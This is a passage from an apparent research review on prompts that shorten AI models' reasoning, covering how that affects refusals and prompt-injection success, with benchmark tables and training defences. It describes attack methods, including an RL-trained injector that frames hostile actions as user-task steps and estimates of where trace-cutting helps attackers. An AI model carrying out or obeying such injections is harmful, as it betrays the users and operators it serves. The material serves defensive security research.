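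*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) distinguishes between a model's verdict and its commitment on ordinary problems. The verdict is the probability that the model will answer correctly if it keeps reasoning, and the commitment is the probability that it would answer correctly if it stopped now. For refusals, a probe at the first token might predict a 90% chance that the model will eventually refuse, but if the model had to answer at that point, it might refuse 90% of the time or only 20%. An attacker who cuts the trace cares about the chance of refusal at the cut, and only experiments that stop the model there can measure it. The comparison of thinking on and off is therefore better evidence for the argument than the high AUROC.

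Steering experiments can test for causation by altering a model's hidden state and measuring the effect. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) steered five chat models on yes-or-no questions. Pushing the hidden state along a direction they had found with a probe often flipped the answer. In the one reasoning model they tried, a probe had some success at predicting the answer, but steering rarely changed it. The steering method may have been too weak, but the result is a reason not to assume that a signal causes the answer because it predicts it.

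There is better causal evidence that the start of the trace matters. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two distilled R1 models, which are small models that DeepSeek trained on the full R1's output. When they made the models begin their traces with a single safety-related word, the attack success rate on StrongReject fell from 37.4% to 4.5% for the 8B model and from 49.2% to 20.1% for the 7B model. Longer openings of up to eight tokens mostly worked no better. The researchers then trained an artificial token for the same purpose. It cut the 8B model's rate to 2.2% when placed at the start of the trace, but with a version placed before the user's prompt, the rate was 41.9%. Over-refusal rose here too, from 5.2% to 11.6% with the token at the start of the trace.

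These interventions show that changing the opening of the trace can change the answer. The rest of the trace may still matter, since the model had to continue from the new opening. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that the trace reinforced refusals in one distilled 8B model, so removing it could weaken them.

### Where refusals settle later

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied two of the same models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and two distilled R1 models. They generated five traces per prompt and five answers per trace, and scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. In all four models, scores varied less among answers that shared a trace than among answers from different traces, so the trace affected the answers. When the trace was fixed, the average standard deviation fell from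 0.212 to 0.108 for the distilled Llama-8B model and from 0.045 to 0.003 for gpt-oss-20b.

The researchers then picked prompts on which different traces led to opposite outcomes. They cut each trace after every sentence and had the model write the rest of the trace and the answer, ten times from each point. This is a better test of whether later thinking can change the outcome, because the model redoes that thinking. The distilled Llama model's first sentence often determined whether it refused, while gpt-oss-20b reached its decision gradually over the whole trace.

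By design, the trace mattered most on these prompts. gpt-oss-20b's answers varied very little overall, which suggests that such prompts are rare. This fits with Ri and colleagues' results. But attackers can choose what to request and how to word it, and a shorter trace would be most likely to help them on borderline prompts. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to reason about safety policies in its trace, whereas the distilled models mainly learned to imitate a larger model's traces. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that this might explain the difference, although the models also differ in size.

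Results from other measurements of hidden states are more mixed. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) compared the states for harmful and harmless prompts in three open models, again including gpt-oss-20b. They were only weakly separated at the start of the trace and much more clearly separated at the start of the answer. This need not contradict the probe results, because the paper measured the overall similarity of the states, while a probe can pick out one small but reliable difference. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), the refusal signal dropped sharply in the last few tokens of thinking in poorly aligned reasoning models, but little or not at all in Phi and Qwen3 models. So for some models, the end of the trace may matter as well as the beginning.

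### Larger models and harder tasks

The four main models are all open and have between 7 and 20 billion parameters. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and on gpt-oss-120b, but with multiple-choice questions instead of harmful requests. On questions that mostly required recall, a probe could read the final answer from the model's internal states long before the trace revealed it. On hard science questions, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved gradually as the model reasoned. Stopping the model once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easier set but only 30% on the harder one, with similar accuracy.

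So whether a model settles on its answer early depends on the task as well as the model. Recognising a plainly harmful request may be closer to recall than to reasoning. A model that has to apply an explicit rule to a sum, as in OpenAI's arithmetic tests, is unlikely to have the right answer at the first token. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that on ordinary reasoning tasks, models typically commit to their final answer after one pivotal step. A think-less prompt that ended the trace before that step could substantially reduce a model's accuracy on those tasks, even if it barely affected the model's refusals.

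## Reasoning effort and attack success in commercial models of 2025 and 2026

In most published tests of recent commercial models, reducing reasoning gave attackers little or no advantage. Lowering the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra from high to low raised the per-attempt success rate of prompt injections by less than two percentage points. Turning thinking off made little difference with Claude Opus 5. The clear exception was the older Claude Opus 4.8 in coding tasks, where turning thinking off made it more than twice as easy to hijack, although it became much harder to hijack in a browser. All of these tests changed a setting instead of using a prompt that shortens reasoning, so they give only a rough idea of what a think-less attack could achieve.

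### GPT-5.6-Terra at three effort levels

The figures for Terra come from *Climbing the Hill*, a September 2026 study by researchers at Pennsylvania State University and Purdue University. The researchers used AgentDyn, a benchmark in which a model works as an agent on 60 realistic tasks in shopping, daily life and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each of its 560 test cases pairs a user's task with an action an attacker wants. The attacker injects text into material the agent reads and succeeds if the agent carries out the action.

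A small language model, Qwen3-4B, wrote the attacks. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever an injection worked. Training it directly against Terra failed because none of its injections worked, which left it no successes to learn from. They therefore trained it first against GPT-5-nano and then against GPT-5.6-Luna, a less robust model in Terra's family. After that, 1.9% of its attempts on Terra's GitHub tasks succeeded, which was enough for it to keep improving.

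The targets reasoned at medium effort during this training. The researchers also ran the trained attacker against Terra at low and high effort, without retraining it. The attacker wrote ten injections per test case. The one-attempt rate is the share of all injections that worked, and the ten-attempt rate is the share of test cases in which at least one of the ten worked.

| Terra's effort | One attempt, all tasks | Ten attempts, all tasks | One attempt, GitHub | One attempt, daily life | One attempt, shopping |
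|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% | 30.6% | 18.3% | 9.4% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 45.0% | 29.2% | 17.9% | 7.9% |
| High | 17.6% | 43.6% | 31.4% | 15.1% | 6.7% |

The overall rates fall slightly at each step. If the test cases at each level were independent samples, the 4.8-point difference on ten attempts would have a standard error of about 3 points. Using the same cases at every level probably makes the comparison more precise. High effort didn't help on the GitHub tasks, the only ones the attacker had trained on.

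The ten-attempt rates are also much lower than they would be if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. At 19.4% per attempt, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 88% of the time, but the measured rate was 48%. Injections must therefore succeed often on some test cases and almost never on others. About 27 more of the 560 cases had at least one successful injection at low effort than at high effort.

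On AgentDojo, another benchmark for prompt injection, the overall attack success rate also fell as effort rose. The drop was larger on tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program, where one-attempt success fell from 63.1% at low effort to 51.4% at high. So effort may make more difference on some kinds of task than the small difference on AgentDyn suggests.

### What an attacker could gain by lowering the effort

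Suppose an operator runs Terra at high effort, and an attacker adds text that always makes it reason as briefly as it does at low effort. If the text has no other effect, the attack success rate on AgentDyn rises by 1.8 points for one attempt (from 17.6% to 19.4%) and by 4.8 points for ten (from 43.6% to 48.4%). If the text works in only 60% of runs, the gain for one attempt is about 1.1 points.

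An attacker would gain far more by getting the operator's system to use a different model. At medium effort, the same attacker succeeded on 69.6% of single attempts against Luna, compared with 18.3% against Terra. An attack that made a router replace Terra with Luna would raise the success rate by about 51 percentage points. Only 2.9% of attempts worked against Sol, the most robust GPT-5.6 model, although the attacker had never trained on Sol.

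An attacker who made Terra skip its reasoning entirely might gain more than the 1.8 points. A model at low effort can still reason, and the study didn't test Terra with no reasoning at all. If a short trace is enough to notice most of the injections that reasoning can catch, attack success rates would hardly change between low and high effort, and most of the increase would come below the lowest level tested. The o1 models were generally easiest to attack at the lowest levels of compute.

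The study also doesn't report how many tokens Terra spent on reasoning. The three effort levels may have differed less in actual compute than their labels suggest, particularly when the agent read the injection.

Even the move from high to low effort could raise attack success more with a better attacker. This one was trained against Terra at medium effort. One trained against Terra at low effort might have found injections that work only when the model reasons briefly.

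The kind of attack may also explain why reasoning helped so little. The paper shows the injections that different versions of the attacker wrote for one test case. The version trained on the older GPT-4o-mini told the agent to abandon the user's task. Those trained on newer models presented the unwanted action as a step that the user's task required, so an agent could think carefully about how to serve the user and still take that step.

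The researchers had instructed the attacker to sound authoritative and urgent, but after training on Luna it dropped most of that pressure and described the task differently. One printed case is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that urgency made the attack work on these models.

### Claude with thinking on and off

Anthropic's tests compare thinking with no thinking, which is closer to the case that the Terra study leaves out. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, Claude did better on one jailbreak test with its reasoning disabled, which already suggested that the comparison might go either way. In a jailbreak, though, the user is the attacker, whereas an agent has to tell its user's instructions apart from a stranger's.

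Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a similar result for prompt injection. Gray Swan, a security company, tested the model as an agent with tools in 19 scenarios. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed was 21.7% with thinking and 14.8% without. Anthropic couldn't investigate properly because it didn't have access to the scenarios or the model's outputs. It added that the model's other prompt-injection tests showed no such pattern.

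Anthropic also wrote that thinking had made previous Claude models more robust. That may be true on Gray Swan's benchmark, but the same card contains exceptions. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 operated a computer through its graphical interface, 41.8% of single attacks succeeded with thinking and 19.0% without it.

On Gray Swan's benchmark, by contrast, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, succeeded less often with thinking than without. Anthropic reported attack success rates at 100 attempts of 9.6% with thinking and 14.4% without.

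Anthropic's other tests cover three surfaces, or kinds of work. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. The browser test allowed ten attempts at each scenario, with 389 scenarios for Opus 4.6 and 129 for later models, for which professional red-teamers had found the attacks. The table gives the results without safeguards, and its last two columns show the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

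| Surface | Model | Attempts that worked, thinking on | Attempts that worked, thinking off | Scenarios breached, thinking on | Scenarios breached, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 17.44% | 57.5% | 95.0% |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.41% | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Coding | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.29% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 20.0% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
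| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 6.21% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.39% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 6.04% | 28.6% | 50.0% |
| Browser | Opus 4.6 | 0.29% | 0.49% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 17.8% | 62.8% | 46.5% |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 4.30% | 8.5% | 11.6% |
| Browser | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 1.01% | 7.0% | 5.4% |

Anthropic has changed its attacks over time, so the rows for Opus 4.6 aren't comparable with those for later models. The figures for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, which also lists the Opus 4.8 results.

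VentureBeat, a technology news site, called the browser figure of 31.5% for Opus 4.8 the highest prompt-injection rate that a frontier lab had published that spring. The article said that safeguards cut the rate to 0.5% and that turning thinking off took it to zero, but the zero applies only with the safeguards on. Without them, turning thinking off lowered the rate from 31.5% to 17.8%, a reduction of a little under half.

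Turning off thinking in Opus 4.8 raised the number of breached coding scenarios from 23 to 38 out of 40 but lowered the number of breached browser scenarios from 81 to 60 out of 129. Both effects are large, and neither looks like chance. The browser drop is nearly three standard errors even if we treat the two sets of runs as independent. The computer-use results cover only 14 scenarios, too few to interpret.

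Most of the differences for Opus 5 could easily be due to chance. Its per-attempt rates in coding correspond to about 45 successes with thinking and 33 without, from 8,000 attempts each, and several of those successes may come from the same scenario. Sonnet 5 may still benefit from thinking in computer use, but the evidence is only four breached scenarios with thinking and seven without.

The cards don't include the data to make the same comparison for every model. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 only with thinking on, and 29.7% of the browser attacks worked on it without safeguards. That figure alone doesn't show whether Mythos 5 resembles Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 in how thinking affects attack success. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026.

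### Why thinking might help an injection succeed

A thinking agent may simply be better at carrying out injected instructions. In Anthropic's browser test, a program checks whether the injected action took place, so an agent that tries to follow an injection but fails counts as safe. The plus-one goal in OpenAI's maths tasks raised the same problem. To measure the effect here, Anthropic would have to count Opus 4.8's attempts to follow injections separately from its successes.

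Skill alone doesn't explain the results very well. Anthropic says Opus 5 is more capable than Opus 4.8 in all areas, but Opus 5 was much harder to hijack and resisted attacks about equally well with and without thinking. Thinking also helped Opus 4.8 resist attacks on coding tasks, where carrying out an injected action presumably takes some skill too.

Thinking might also give a model reasons to comply, as it seemed to for Qwen3 with harmful requests. When an injection looks like part of the user's task, an agent that reasons about it may find grounds to accept it, while an agent that answers directly might ignore the same text because it looks out of place. I find this plausible for browser agents, since web pages contain many instructions that an agent legitimately has to follow, but Anthropic published no reasoning traces that would test it.

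Another possibility is that the red-teamers had fitted their attacks to models that think. They found the browser attacks by testing Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused those attacks on Opus 4.8. If thinking was on during the original tests, the red-teamers might have kept the attacks that exploit a chain of reasoning.

The attacks succeeded on 40.0% of attempts against Opus 4.7 with thinking and 41.1% without. If fitting alone explained the gap, it should be clearest on that model. Fitting could still explain part of the result if the attacks that carried over to Opus 4.8 were mainly those that depend on reasoning.

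The coding attacks were produced differently, by Gray Swan training Shade against Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. Thinking lowered the success rate of these attacks on every model that Anthropic tested alongside Opus 4.8. For Sonnet 4.6, the success rate per attempt was 12.71% with thinking and 45.26% without, and for Opus 4.7 it was 2.34% with thinking and 10.43% without. In the browser, the same two models had nearly equal rates in both modes. The effect of thinking therefore seems to depend more on the surface, or the attacks used on it, than on any general tendency of Claude's reasoning.

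"Thinking on" is also only a setting. If Claude skipped thinking after tool results more often in one kind of task than another, the label would cover different amounts of reasoning in each. The cards don't report how many thinking tokens the model used when it read an injection.

### What emptying Claude's trace would gain

If emptying Opus 4.8's reasoning trace made the model behave as it does with thinking off, a coding injection that did this every time would raise the success rate per attempt from 7.03% to 17.44%. An injection that did it in 60% of runs would raise the rate to about 13.3% (0.6 × 17.44% + 0.4 × 7.03%). That gain would be much larger than the one available from lowering Terra's effort.

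For an attacker with 200 attempts, the share of coding scenarios breached would rise from 57.5% to as much as 95%. These conditions favor the attacker, however, because Shade had trained on the same scenarios and a real attacker who tried 200 times would risk detection.

In the browser, emptying the trace in 60% of runs would instead lower the success rate from 31.5% to about 23.3%. An attacker could respond by using think-less text only where it helps, since they can reasonably guess that a coding agent will read text planted in a code repository and a browser agent will read text planted in a web page.

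A think-less attack on Opus 5 would gain almost nothing on any surface. Turning thinking off increased attack success most in the browser, by 0.6 points per attempt, which amounts to four more breached scenarios out of 129. Opus 5 resisted nearly all of these attacks even with thinking off, so thinking could add little protection.

All of this assumes that Claude behaves the same way whether an operator turns thinking off or a prompt persuades it not to think, which may not be true. A model with thinking off may do some of its reasoning in its visible text, as Qwen3 sometimes did, whereas a model that has just accepted an instruction to hurry has already followed one instruction from an untrusted source. But a demand not to think could also look suspicious and make the model more cautious.

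### How safeguards hide the difference

Operators usually run these models with added safeguards. Anthropic's main safeguards against prompt injection are probes, small detectors that read the model's internal representations and flag tool results that look like injected instructions. A stronger option called auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

With safeguards on, the 13.7-point gap between Opus 4.8's two browser results shrank to half a point. With auto mode, one attack in 1,290 succeeded in each setting. These figures alone show almost no effect from thinking.

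More of the gap remained in coding. With safeguards, 2.09% of single attempts succeeded with thinking and 4.11% without. This difference of about two percentage points grew with repeated attempts, and over 200 attempts the attacker breached 15 of 40 scenarios with thinking and 26 without. Even when safeguards stop most attempts, an attacker who keeps trying can still benefit from cutting the model's reasoning short.

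Developers who build directly on the model may not have this protection. According to VentureBeat, the browser figures with safeguards apply to Anthropic's own products, and the model comes without those safeguards through the API. These developers also control whether the model thinks, and turning thinking off in a coding agent built on Opus 4.8 would make the agent easier to hijack.

### Do developers test prompts that shorten reasoning?

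In 2025, OpenAI tried a think-less prompt on o1-mini and o1-preview. The prompt-injection sections of Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 describe tests that vary the thinking setting and let the attacker write the injection, but they don't report whether the injection changed how long the model thought. Some of Shade's successful attacks might have worked partly by shortening the trace, and the published results would not show it.

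The Opus 5 card gives even less information about how thinking affects refusals of harmful requests. Anthropic tested whether its models would refuse 112 malicious computer-use tasks, and for the Opus and Sonnet models it averaged the results with and without thinking. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of the time, but this average doesn't show whether the refusal rate differed between the two modes.

Other companies had published less as of spring 2026. VentureBeat compared their disclosures and found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single robustness score for prompt injection. That score covered known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google published no figure for Gemini 3, and Meta's figures measured its separate guardrails. VentureBeat mentioned no test of shortened reasoning at any of the three companies, but it wasn't looking for one.

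Such a test would take little extra work because Anthropic already has the scenarios, the attacks and results in both modes. It could add think-less text to half of the injections and neutral text of the same length to the rest, then record the thinking tokens on the step where the model reads the injection.

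## Training that keeps a model safe when its reasoning is cut

A developer can train a model to keep reasoning when a prompt tells it not to, or to answer safely with little or no reasoning. In the one published attempt at the first approach, a small DeepSeek-R1 model still skipped its reasoning in more than 70% of attacked cases. Training for safe answers has worked better. Two models trained by a team from Meta, Georgia Tech and IBM responded safely to at least 96% of a set of harmful requests, even after an attacker had replaced their entire reasoning.

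The kind of training that matters more depends on the task. A model can refuse a harmful request in one sentence, but training in safe refusals won't help it with an arithmetic problem it has to work out while ignoring planted wrong answers.

### Teaching a model to resume its thinking

Zhu and colleagues tried to repair the weakness they had found, in which an empty thinking block makes open models skip their reasoning. They took the idea from research on refusals. Safety training often affects only the first few words of a reply, so a model that gets past those words will carry on with a harmful answer. One remedy is to train on replies that start badly and then recover. Thinking recovery alignment does the same for reasoning:

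1. Take a reply that begins by skipping its thinking, and keep only the first few tokens.
2. Attach a complete thinking trace, so that the example starts with a skip and goes on to reason in full.
3. Mix these examples with normal ones and fine-tune the model on both.

The researchers tested the result on DeepSeek-R1-1.5B. The last column of the table applies their figures to the earlier invented example, in which an attack succeeds 40% of the time on short traces and 5% on normal ones.

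| Attack | Skipped thinking, before | Skipped thinking, after | Attack success in the example, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered template | 100% | 71.2% | 29.9% |
| Optimised string of odd text | 100% | 76.8% | 31.9% |
| Planted backdoor | 100% | 98.2% | 39.4% |

In the example, attack success before the training would be 40% in every row. Recovery training would therefore cut it by about a quarter for the altered template, by a fifth for the odd strings, and by almost nothing for the backdoor.

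The backdoor probably survives because the recovery examples don't contain its trigger phrase, and a defender who doesn't know the phrase can't add it. The examples train the model to resume thinking after an ordinary skip, but the attacker separately trained the model to skip when the phrase appears.

The test measured whether the model skipped its thinking, not whether its answers became safer. It also provides little evidence about prompts that only shorten a trace. A model that reads an urgent sentence usually starts reasoning normally and stops a little early, and the recovery examples include no such cases. If the missing part is the final check, as it mostly was when Rodionov and colleagues added irrelevant text, a model trained on those examples might still leave it out.

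Rewards can also help keep a model thinking. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), Kim, Tajwar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning. A reply received no reward unless it contained both thought delimiters in the right order. Correctly formatted replies were scored for safety on harmful prompts and for helpfulness on harmless ones. But the rule as stated checks only for the delimiters, so an empty thought block would apparently pass.

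Kim and colleagues also found that safety training can stop a model from thinking. When they trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward soon reached its maximum and the responses became much shorter, because the model had learned that a stock refusal was enough. It then refused harmless requests too. Adding harmless prompts, which take some thought to answer well, kept the reasoning traces long. Raising the share of harmful prompts made the model safer, but it also made the model refuse more and reason less.

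### Training both modes at once

Wang and colleagues tested three hybrid image-reading models in *One Model, Two Modes* and found them less safe in thinking mode than in non-thinking mode. Their method, DuoAlign, published in November 2026, trains the two modes together.

For each training request, the model writes four responses with thinking on and four with it off, and a second model judges them. On harmful requests, an unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe one 0.6. The reasoning gets its own score, so a harmful trace followed by a safe answer gets −0.4 for the trace and 0.6 for the answer. Training can then discourage the harmful reasoning without discouraging the safe answer.

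Reinforcement learning of this kind strengthens a response according to its advantage, A, which is how far its reward r exceeds the average μ for its group, divided by the spread σ:

A = (r − μ) / σ

This fails when a model always gives the same kind of answer. If all four thinking responses are unsafe, each has r = μ = −1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. DuoAlign therefore adds a comparison with the direct answers whenever those score better on average:

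A = (r − μ_on) / σ + 0.5 × (r − μ_off) / σ

Suppose all four direct answers to the same request are safe, so μ_off = 0.6. The spread of the eight rewards is 0.8, and each thinking response gets A = 0 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = −1. Because A is no longer zero, these responses now provide a training signal to change the model. The comparison applies in one direction only. When the direct answers are weaker, they get more weight in training instead.

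The training set had 4,000 examples: 1,500 harmful requests, 1,500 harmless ones, 700 maths problems with images and 300 general instructions. Before each half of the training, Wang and colleagues selected harmful requests that the current model still sometimes answered unsafely.

The balance scores and the share of requests on which each mode failed let us estimate rates for the harder of the two test sets. Each cell shows the rate before and after training.

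| Model | Attack success, thinking off | Attack success, thinking on | Over-refusal, thinking off | Over-refusal, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 35% → 22% | 55% → 25% | 13% → 15% | 4% → 11% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% → 17% | 54% → 21% | 16% → 21% | 2% → 11% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36% → 22% | 50% → 25% | 16% → 20% | 6% → 16% |

Attack success fell with thinking on and off, and the gap between the two modes nearly closed. Over-refusal rose everywhere, but most with thinking on, where it had been low.

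A think-less attack that emptied the trace every time would still slightly lower the attacker's success rate on these models, but being able to use either mode raises it. After training, Qwen3.5-4B gave an unsafe answer in at least one mode to 32.4% of the harder requests, compared with about 25% with thinking on. Access to both modes therefore added about 7 percentage points, compared with 5 before training, although the model was much safer overall. As before, some of this gain comes simply from having a second attempt.

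Wang and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3.5-4B on thinking responses alone, and the training partly carried over to direct answers. This version's balance score in its weaker mode was 78.3. The direct mode had scored 74.4 before training, so it must have improved by at least 3.9 points. Training both modes raised the weaker one to 83.0. The main comparisons don't include a version trained only on direct answers, so transfer in the other direction is unknown.

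A prompt that makes the model stop reasoning halfway leaves it with a partial trace. This case fits neither mode, and DuoAlign's training did not include it.

### Teaching a model the rules it should reason about

Cutting a model's reasoning short can only remove protection that the reasoning provides, and in many open models it provided none. Reasoning did protect OpenAI's o-series models, and their training is a likely reason. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI taught them its safety rules.

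OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then put the relevant safety rules in the model's instructions, collected responses whose reasoning referred to those rules, and deleted the rules from the instructions in the collected examples. Training on these examples taught the model to recall the rules and reason about them when they weren't in its instructions. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning with a reward model that was given the rules.

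OpenAI argued that earlier models failed partly because they had to respond instantly. It reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The headline results also don't include a test of o1 with its reasoning cut short. Deliberative alignment could explain why o1-preview resisted human testers better when it reasoned for longer. It is less clearly needed to explain the results of the arithmetic tests, where the prompt stated the rule.

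Training another model on such reasoning works less well. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, had reasoning models write safety reasoning and trained ordinary chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on it. The chat models learned to reason about safety but still gave unsafe answers. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, more than half of the answers were safe for many of the requests that had first received an unsafe one.

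The unsafe answers' internal representations were also closer to those the original chat model would have produced. Pathmanathan and Huang used this to choose, from eight answers, the one least similar to the original model's. This cut attack success by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks, but scores on general tests fell by 8% to 11%. Their result suggests that new reasoning habits are added to old behaviour without replacing it. If so, a think-less prompt might bring back whatever the model did before, which could be a refusal or a harmful answer, though the researchers didn't test this.

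*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that simply distilling reasoning into a model made it less safe, both with and without slow thinking. By contrast, in the gpt-oss family, which was already safe and had the strongest safety training, slow thinking cut the success of one attack by 9.5% to 35.2%. The attack forces a harmful opening onto the model's response.

### Do robust models gain more from reasoning?

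McDonald and colleagues predict a similar pattern for robustness in general. Under their Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), extra computation while answering protects a model more when the attacked input resembles its training data, so models that are already robust should gain the most.

For their main test, the researchers used three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, with no training, a little training or a lot of training on altered images. The prompt asked for one word, such as the shape of a ball. An attacker with full access to the model then changed the pixels step by step until the model gave a wrong word the attacker had chosen. As a defence, the researchers added a correct description of the object and a rule to trust it over the picture. They repeated the description up to five times to make the model process more text. The table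 shows how many steps the attacker needed, averaged over 12 combinations of image and question.

| Training on altered images | No rule | Description once | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| A little | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| A lot | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |

The defence added about one step for the weakest model and 38 for the strongest. When the attacker was limited to smaller pixel changes, the lightly trained version also benefited, going from 18.8 steps to 27.2. This fits the hypothesis, because smaller changes leave the image closer to what that model had seen in training.

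But most of the strongest model's gain came from simply adding the rule. Going from one description to five added only 12.4 steps, and the standard errors of the two averages are 9.8 and 8.4, so that increase could be chance. The experiment is evidence that robust models make more use of a rule, and weaker evidence that they make more use of computation.

The extra computation was also in the prompt, because these models have no thinking trace. That makes the result weak evidence about reasoning models, but it suggests that an operator could defend a model by repeating a rule in the prompt, which adds computation that an attacker's request to think less can't remove.

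A second test used the 200 altered images on which OpenAI had tested o1-v. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the strongest LLaVA's accuracy on these images from 62.0% to 73.0%. Two much larger models with no special training on altered images gained little (27.0% to 27.5% and 13.0% to 18.0%), so size alone doesn't produce the benefit. The strongest LLaVA's accuracy rose almost identically on the unaltered images, from 62.0% to 72.5%. The alterations therefore seem not to have affected it, and its gain reflects better image recognition rather than resistance to an attack.

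One result from InternVL, the reasoning model that gained from longer traces after hardening, complicates the prediction. The researchers hardened it in several ways, and the versions with more of their training devoted to resisting attacks were more accurate on altered images when they hardly reasoned, but benefited less from extra reasoning. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already provided most of the gain that reasoning could.

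Training may therefore create a compute advantage and later remove it, because a weak model can't use its reasoning to resist attacks, a stronger one can, and a very strong one resists without it. Claude Opus 5 may be in that last group, since it stopped nearly all prompt injections with thinking on or off. This outcome is better for a defender even though the compute advantage disappears, because cutting the model's reasoning short no longer weakens its resistance. The hypothesis has mostly been tested on images, and I am extrapolating it to think-less prompts.

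### When an attack breaks or replaces the trace

Two of the training methods were tested against attacks on the reasoning itself. Kim and colleagues attacked their model with strings optimised to make it write a harmful answer immediately after the opening delimiter, where its reasoning should have been. In 31% of responses, the model never wrote the closing delimiter.

The model still resisted 83.8% of the attacks in those broken responses, compared with 92.8% when the closing delimiter was present. A version trained to imitate reasoning traces, without reinforcement learning, resisted 78.9% and 82.7%, respectively. The attacked model sometimes began a harmful answer and then refused, and sometimes wrote a whole harmful answer inside the thinking block and a safe one after it.

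These figures don't measure the effect of losing the trace. The strings may have broken the format most often on requests where the model was weakest anyway, and a missing delimiter could also mean that the model never stopped reasoning. Kim and colleagues expected ending the reasoning at a fixed limit to make their models safer, but they didn't test this.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* that models tend to continue whatever reasoning they are given. When they started DeepSeek-R1-32B's reasoning with 200 words from the much less safe 1.5B model, the 32B model's share of safe responses to StrongReject fell from 72.2% to 35.1%. Starting the 1.5B model's reasoning with 200 words from the 32B model raised the smaller model's share from 14.0% to 51.1%.

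RECAP trains a model to recover from flawed reasoning. For half of the safety prompts, the researchers inserted up to 500 words of such reasoning at the beginning of the trace. The inserted text leaned towards helping with harmful requests and towards refusing harmless ones. The reward depended only on the final response, so the model had to reject the inserted reasoning to earn it. The model learned only from the tokens it wrote itself.

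The table compares RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The first four columns of numbers show the share of safe responses, and the last column shows how helpfully the model answered harmless requests that look suspicious.

| Model and training | StrongReject | Harmful start to trace | Whole trace replaced | WildJailbreak | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B, original | 57.8% | 45.1% | Not reported | 24.4% | 90.4% |
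| R1-Llama-8B, ordinary | 96.8% | 79.2% | 70.3% | 72.9% | 78.0% |
| R1-Llama-8B, RECAP | 99.7% | 98.7% | 98.1% | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| R1-Qwen-14B, original | 68.7% | 49.2% | Not reported | 34.4% | 96.0% |
| R1-Qwen-14B, ordinary | 99.0% | 80.5% | 73.5% | 77.6% | 96.8% |
| R1-Qwen-14B, RECAP | 99.0% | 98.1% | 96.5% | 91.7% | 96.8% |

Replacing the whole trace comes closest to a think-less attack, because the model has to answer without any reasoning of its own. For harmful requests, it is probably a harder test than an empty trace, because empty traces made R1 models safer in *SAFECHAIN*. The ordinary training gave almost perfect results on StrongReject with normal reasoning, so a developer who tested only that way would have missed that 27% to 30% of responses became unsafe when the trace was tampered with.

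Peng and colleagues also reset the 8B model's reasoning repeatedly, telling it to ignore what it had written and then inserting the harmful start again. After three rounds, 97.4% of its responses were still safe, compared with 69.7% for the ordinary version. These attacks require write access to the reasoning trace, which an ordinary user doesn't have. The results also don't cover tasks where the safe response depends on working something out. A model could learn to refuse after a corrupted trace and still follow an injected instruction that looks like part of its job.

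### Training directly on think-less prompts

No published study appears to have trained a model directly against a think-less prompt. Thinking recovery alignment comes closest, but its training examples alter the model's reply rather than the request. A developer could insert text that discourages thinking into some training prompts and reward the model for safe, correct answers regardless of how long it reasoned.

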